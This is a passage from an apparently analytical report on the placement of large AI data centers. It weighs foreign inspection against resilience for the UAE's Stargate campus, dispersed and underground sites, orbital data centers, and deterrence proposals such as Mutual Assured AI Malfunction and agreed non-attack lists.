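G42's voluntary monitoring system may not cover the whole campus. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes US Undersecretary of State Jacob Helberg describing the system as covering clusters that G42 uses and owns. If G42 does keep a fifth of the chips, the other four-fifths may be outside the system. The US government has legal authority over the American companies that would own most of those chips, but neither that authority nor the monitoring system would give other governments any information.

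### Iran's threat and the reported redesign

In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, was a potential target, and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Officials had not made the location public, so the episode suggests that keeping a gigawatt campus's address secret is not a reliable way to protect it. The location also conflicts with Harack and colleagues' advice to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites.

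On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans. The report's six unnamed sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

| Reported change or statement | Who says so |
|---|---|
| The project will probably become a network of sites across the country, and some may be underground | Four unnamed sources |
| The design will include interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles | Three unnamed sources |
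| Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, may go inside mountains | Two unnamed sources |
| The first phase will continue, with some added protection | The same two sources |
| Blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling are likely | One unnamed source |
| Work is going to plan, and the details are under "continuous review" | G42 |

G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign in its statement. Both accounts could be true, since the first phase can go to plan while officials rethink the rest. Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) repeats the Reuters account, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that the chief executive of Dubai Airports has said on the record that parts of the city's new airport may go underground,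 so the Emirati authorities are evidently thinking about burying infrastructure in general.

Most of the campus can still change, because four of its five gigawatts are only planned. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project, has been under construction since 2025. Reuters expected 200 megawatts of it to start operating in 2026, while the embassy says 500. The lower figure looks more likely, because El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reported in October that a first phase of 200 megawatts was almost finished. An executive at a state AI company told the newspaper that work had never stopped.

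### What the redesign would do to inspection and survival

Suppose the first gigawatt stays where it is and the other four are split across ten 400-megawatt sites. Nobody has published such a plan, but the example makes the scale of the reported changes concrete.

Dispersal on this scale would hinder outside observation very little, because these sites would be about as easy to find by satellite as the original campus. Each would be 40 times the size at which outsiders can detect most unconcealed data centers, and most of the UAE is flat desert, where a large building site is easy to see.

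Building underground hides more, but observers could probably still tell that something large was there from the tunnel entrances, piles of rock and at least 400 megawatts of heat. They would have more trouble estimating its computing power if a designer worried about drones also sheltered the cooling fans, or replaced them with a system that is harder to see and hit.

Splitting the project across 11 sites would leave the number of chips to inspect unchanged but require more inspectors. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the full project would have 2.5 million chips, or about 35,000 racks of 72. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at one site takes about ten staff, allowing for shifts and leave, so 11 sites would need 110. That is slightly more than the whole inspectorate of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency. Even at $130,000 each, salaries would total $14 million a year. Building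 5 gigawatts costs around $190 billion at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the cost of inspecting 11 sites is no reason to build on a single campus.

The main difficulty is access. If the UAE put military data in two of the 11 sites and closed both to inspectors, the inspectors would lose sight of 800 megawatts. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, which could complete a frontier-sized training run in a day and a half. Even with free access to the other nine sites, inspectors could not rule out a forbidden run. Underground sites are also harder to search when inspectors are allowed in, because an unlisted room behind a rock wall is much less obvious than an unlisted building in a desert.

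Dispersal helps less with survival than it might seem to. A drone damages one building, and the original campus would already have spread its buildings over 26 square kilometers, an area about 5 km across. Separate sites do protect the equipment that those buildings would have shared, such as substations and gas pipelines. Also, if firefighters cut the power at one site, the other ten would keep running.

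The sites could still all be linked through the electricity grid. At full capacity, the project could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If all 5 gigawatts switched to backup power at once, the country's grid would lose about 20% of its load, compared with about 4% in the Virginia event of July 2026. Moving the sites apart would not prevent this if they shared a grid and had the same protective settings.

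Air-defense interceptors would also have to be spread across 11 sites instead of concentrated at one campus, so an attacker could look for the least protected site. Brookings doubts that any hardening would work reliably against a sustained campaign of cheap drones, or against attacks on the power supply outside the fence. Every site in the UAE would remain within Iran's range. The redesign would therefore limit the damage from each successful strike, but a long war could still disable most of the network.

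The 2025 bargain could provide better insurance. If the UAE finances American data centers as large as its own, some of that capacity could take over when the Gulf sites fail, since a war with Iran is unlikely to disable both. But the published commitment covers only funding, and American users will presumably fill the capacity with their own work. The companies would need a separate contract that reserved chips for an emergency.

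### Five placements compared

The table compares five ways to place about a gigawatt of IT power. The inspection judgments assume that foreign governments want to check compliance with a rule, since a host can always inspect its own territory.

| Placement | Who can inspect | How visible it is | Inspection workload | Loss from one event | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domestic campus | The host state, and foreigners only by its invitation, because the land and the operator are under the same government | Very visible, because of its cooling, substations and years of construction | Lowest, because one resident team is enough | Potentially everything, because all buildings share a location and power supply | Lowest, about $38 billion, because nothing is duplicated |
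| Several domestic sites on separate grids | The same as for one campus, because no new government is involved | High, as long as each site is above about 100 megawatts | Moderate: a team at each site but only one government to negotiate with | One site in a fire or blackout, but all of them under a government order | Somewhat higher, because each site needs its own power connection and guards |
| Sites split among allies | Each host at its own site, while the operator's home state can demand records from all of them | Usually high, but lower where permits are secret and the press is restricted | Higher, because inspectors need an agreement with every host | One country's share, unless the allies are in the same war or the home state orders a shutdown | Higher again, because of extra legal work, security and long-distance connections |
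| Hardened or underground sites | The host state, which may exclude foreigners if the military uses the site | Lower, because outsiders see the power lines and excavation but not the building | High per site, because inspectors have to search for hidden rooms | Less from a drone, but still a whole site if its power or cooling fails | High, because of excavation and air defense, though no public estimate covers a gigawatt |
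| Orbital data centers | The state that registers the satellites, and in practice nobody after launch | Easy to track, but the computing is invisible | Manageable before launch, close to impossible afterward | One satellite in a collision, but possibly all of them in a software failure | Highest, about eight times as much as on land before counting chips |

The first two rows differ much more in resilience than in verification. Going from one campus to five large ones requires four more inspection teams, but a fire or a local power failure no longer stops everything. Verification and resilience conflict only mildly at this scale, but they conflict more once the sites become small or closed.

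Splitting sites among allies is harder to judge because much depends on which allies host them. It is the only arrangement on land that can survive an order from one host government. If a developer has one campus in Texas and another in Abu Dhabi, the same storm or blackout won't hit both, but the Abu Dhabi campus is exposed to a war that will probably never reach Texas. A second campus in Finland or Canada would add less risk.

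Hardening can be added to the other arrangements, whether a developer has one campus or ten. Some measures, such as blast-resistant walls, backup cooling and interceptors outside the fence, barely affect inspection because inspectors can still count racks. A developer could choose these measures and leave tunnels to operators that have military data to protect.

### Data centers in orbit

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch up to one million data center satellites. Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* describes the first design. Each satellite carries a version of one Nvidia rack, with 72 GPUs that use 175 kilowatts on average and up to 250 at peak. A solar array supplies 210 kilowatts, so the satellite could not run at its peak for long without stored energy.

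At the average figure, matching a gigawatt site would take:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 175 kilowatts per satellite ≈ 5,700 satellites

The full million satellites would have 175 gigawatts of power, about 11 times the combined IT power of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's inventory. To keep its license, SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033 and 100,000 by 2035. Those 100,000 would have 17.5 gigawatts, slightly more than the whole inventory has today. None of these satellites is in orbit. Elon Musk expects the first launches in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google launched an experimental satellite for its own project in October 2026, and Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 satellites.

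No state owns the space that a satellite passes through, so an orbital data center has no host state in the usual sense. Instead, under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and continually supervise it. For a satellite that an American company launches from Florida, the United States would normally be the registering state, the operator's home state and the supplier of the chips. An inspector whom the United States turns away may therefore have no other government to ask, whereas an inspector refused access to a data center on the ground can sometimes try another government.

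Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives parties a reciprocal right to visit each other's stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It does not cover satellites in orbit, which an inspector could not easily reach anyway.

Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips on the ground, before launch. Checking 5,700 satellites would mean checking 5,700 racks, about as many as there are at Abilene. They would only have to do it once, because nobody can smuggle chips out of orbit or quietly add more to a finished satellite. But an operator can change the software at any time, and outsiders have no proven way to check what the chips are computing. Observers on the ground could measure the solar arrays, which limit sustained power as cooling equipment does for a building.

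*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, points out that a single strike can't disable a constellation of many small satellites, whereas damage to one part of a giant platform might ruin all of it. But satellites that train a model together may have to fly only hundreds of meters apart, which makes collisions more likely. Debris is also a shared risk, and the FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 km, while four of the six planned layers are higher than that. The whole network would also depend on one company's software and one government's license.

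Cost rules out orbit for now. NSDPI cites a model in which a gigawatt costs $135.6 billion over five years in orbit and $16.6 billion on land, excluding chips. If both needed the $26 billion of servers and networking that Epoch AI assumes, orbit would cost nearly four times as much. The model may overstate the cost of SpaceX's design, because it assumes that satellites are in sunlight only 60% of the time and SpaceX plans an orbit with almost constant sunlight. But it also leaves out insurance and maintenance, which would add to the cost. Orbit becomes slightly cheaper than land only in a scenario where launch costs fall from $1,600 per kilogram to $30 and the satellites improve greatly. Cheaper launches alone would not be enough, because even at $1 per kilogram the total would be $58.9 billion.

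### Whether training compute should survive an attack

A developer wants its training runs to survive, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the world would be safer if those runs couldn't. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from the fear that one state will try to build AI far more capable than people and use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it. Rivals would have every reason to prevent this. They could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, disable the site's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after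 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If they are right, a training cluster that nobody can disable is dangerous. Its owner could make a bid for dominance without worrying about sabotage. Rivals might attack during construction because they would expect to lose the chance later. That risk is a serious drawback of hardening, since an underground campus takes years to dig and is visible for most of that time.

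Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill few civilians. American developers mostly build near cities. Moving the sites would make a strike less deadly, but it could make one more tempting, because an attacker would have less reason to fear outrage and retaliation. Whether that is good depends on whether one wants the threat of sabotage to be credible.

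One objection is that rivals may not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government could miss a real breakthrough or launch an attack over an imagined one. Satellite images can't show what a campus's chips are computing, which supports his argument. Defenders of the deterrence theory can reply that states also have spies and hackers, and that a government planning a bid for dominance can't be sure they will fail. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about missed breakthroughs, but it doesn't address the risk that a government is attacked over a breakthrough it never made.

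Timing also matters, because bombing a data center is useful only while the model is in training. The owner of a finished model can run it at another site. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer limits that apply well before the danger point. MIRI's later draft treaty, with its low ceiling on training compute, is one attempt to define them. Such limits let a rival act earlier, but the rival then has to threaten force over a model that may be harmless.

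Critics also worry about escalation. A missile strike on a campus in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power, even if the attacker said its aims were limited. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would start with espionage and covert cyberattacks and keep physical strikes in reserve. That lowers the risk, but the weaker methods may achieve little against a developer that keeps good checkpoints. The strikes in 2026 show that physical attacks on data centers are possible, but not that a government would risk starting a war to carry one out, which is what deterrence requires. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all hit data centers belonging to enemies they were already fighting, and there is no sign that any of them did it to stop a dangerous model.

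A campus that is vulnerable to one rival is also vulnerable to other attackers and to accidents. The chips in Abu Dhabi could be open to sabotage by China as part of a stable balance, but Iran might destroy them for unrelated reasons. A fire or a grid failure could have the same effect. Customers would then lose services unrelated to a race for dominance.

The best answer to this objection is to treat serving models, storing weights and training new models separately. Hospitals and businesses have good reason to want service that survives an attack, and a safe copy of the weights poses little threat by itself. The deterrence argument applies mainly to the ability to keep training more capable models. A government could therefore encourage backups for service and leave the largest training clusters without a quick replacement. But the same chips can run models and train them, so a backup for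 service is also a backup for training unless someone restricts its use.

Inspection offers some of the same reassurance without an attack. If rivals could verify that a cluster was being run within agreed limits, they would have less reason to want it to be vulnerable. Without inspection, a state's effort to protect its training compute may well look to others like preparation for a race. The case for letting training survive is therefore much stronger when the sites are open to inspectors.

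### Arrangements that serve both aims

#### Several large declared sites

The simplest compromise is to divide the chips among a handful of sites, each large enough to be seen from outside, without creating more sites than inspectors can staff. For a service that needs one gigawatt and must survive the loss of any one site, five sites would need 250 megawatts each. Ten sites would need about 111 megawatts each and less spare capacity overall, saving about $5 billion. Inspectors for the extra five sites would cost at most $6.5 million a year, so ten sites would be cheaper. But sites of that size are close to the point where outside coverage gets poor, and each has to wait for its own grid connection. Between five and ten sites is probably right for a gigawatt, and a larger project could have more.

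The mainland United States has only three main, separate grids, covering the east, the west and most of Texas. A developer with five sites there would have to put some of them on the same grid. It could give those sites their own power plants or make sure their protective controls don't all react in the same way.

The developer would have to declare every site, including any that it rents, and arrange its training so that a run can continue when one site drops out. The host government would have to let inspectors live near each site and admit them without negotiating each visit. A rival government would have to accept the same terms at home. All of them would also have to agree to count linked sites as one cluster, or developers could use the arrangement to get around limits on training.

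#### Monitored spare capacity

Spare chips improve resilience but would worry an inspector. The five-site design has 250 megawatts more than it needs on a normal day. With chips like those at Abilene, that is about 309,000 H100e. Running at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a frontier-sized run of 10^26 operations in less than five days. To a suspicious rival, this looks like a hidden training program that is ready to start.

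The two sides could agree to make the spare chips useful for serving users but poor at training. One way is to adapt Scher and Thiergart's proposal to divide chips into small groups with slow connections between them. The chips could then handle users' requests every day and take on more if another site failed. If the developer also wanted them as a backup for training, it could install fast cables in advance and let inspectors seal them. After a disaster, it would notify the inspectors, break the seals and resume training from a checkpoint while they watched.

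If inspectors had 24 hours to arrive before training restarted, the developer would lose a day, which is little compared with the years it takes to rebuild a campus. The developer would also have to show inspectors its network cabling, and it could no longer use spare chips for secret experiments. The inspectorate would need staff on call at all hours, and the host government would have to promise them entry during an emergency. That promise is the hardest part to rely on, because a government at war may close its borders. The parties should decide beforehand whether the developer may restart without the inspectors if they can't get in, and what records it must keep for them.

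#### Agreed protection from attack

States could also promise not to attack each other's declared sites. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement for nuclear facilities in 1988. Every January 1 they exchange lists of the protected facilities, and they have kept doing so through several crises. The agreement is a modest precedent, because it has no inspections and no larger war has tested it. But it shows that bitter rivals can give each other a list of valuable targets and both see a benefit.

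Protection from physical attack and cyberattack could be limited to AI sites that their owners have declared and whose activity inspectors can confirm. That would reward states for declaring sites, whereas most verification schemes only punish them for hiding sites. It would also keep part of the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want, because if a government expelled the inspectors, its sites would lose their protection and rivals would have a warning and a reason to act.

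Each government would have to keep military work away from the protected sites, because an enemy won't spare a data center used to choose military targets. It would also have to order its own armed forces and hackers to leave the listed sites alone, and disclose the locations of the sites it wants protected. Disclosure is a small concession for a gigawatt campus, which outsiders can find anyway, but a large one for an underground site whose safety depends on secrecy, so governments might leave such sites off the list.

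An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Iran, so it would do little to protect the campus in Abu Dhabi. Iran would have to make its own promise, and it would have little reason to while the first phase stands near an American air base. Nobody can move that phase now, but the later sites could go farther from bases, with military data in separate small facilities. The large facilities could then remain above ground and open to inspection. The UAE has apparently not settled its plan, and G42 needs to satisfy Washington by April 2027, so both governments can still ask for this design before the later sites are built.
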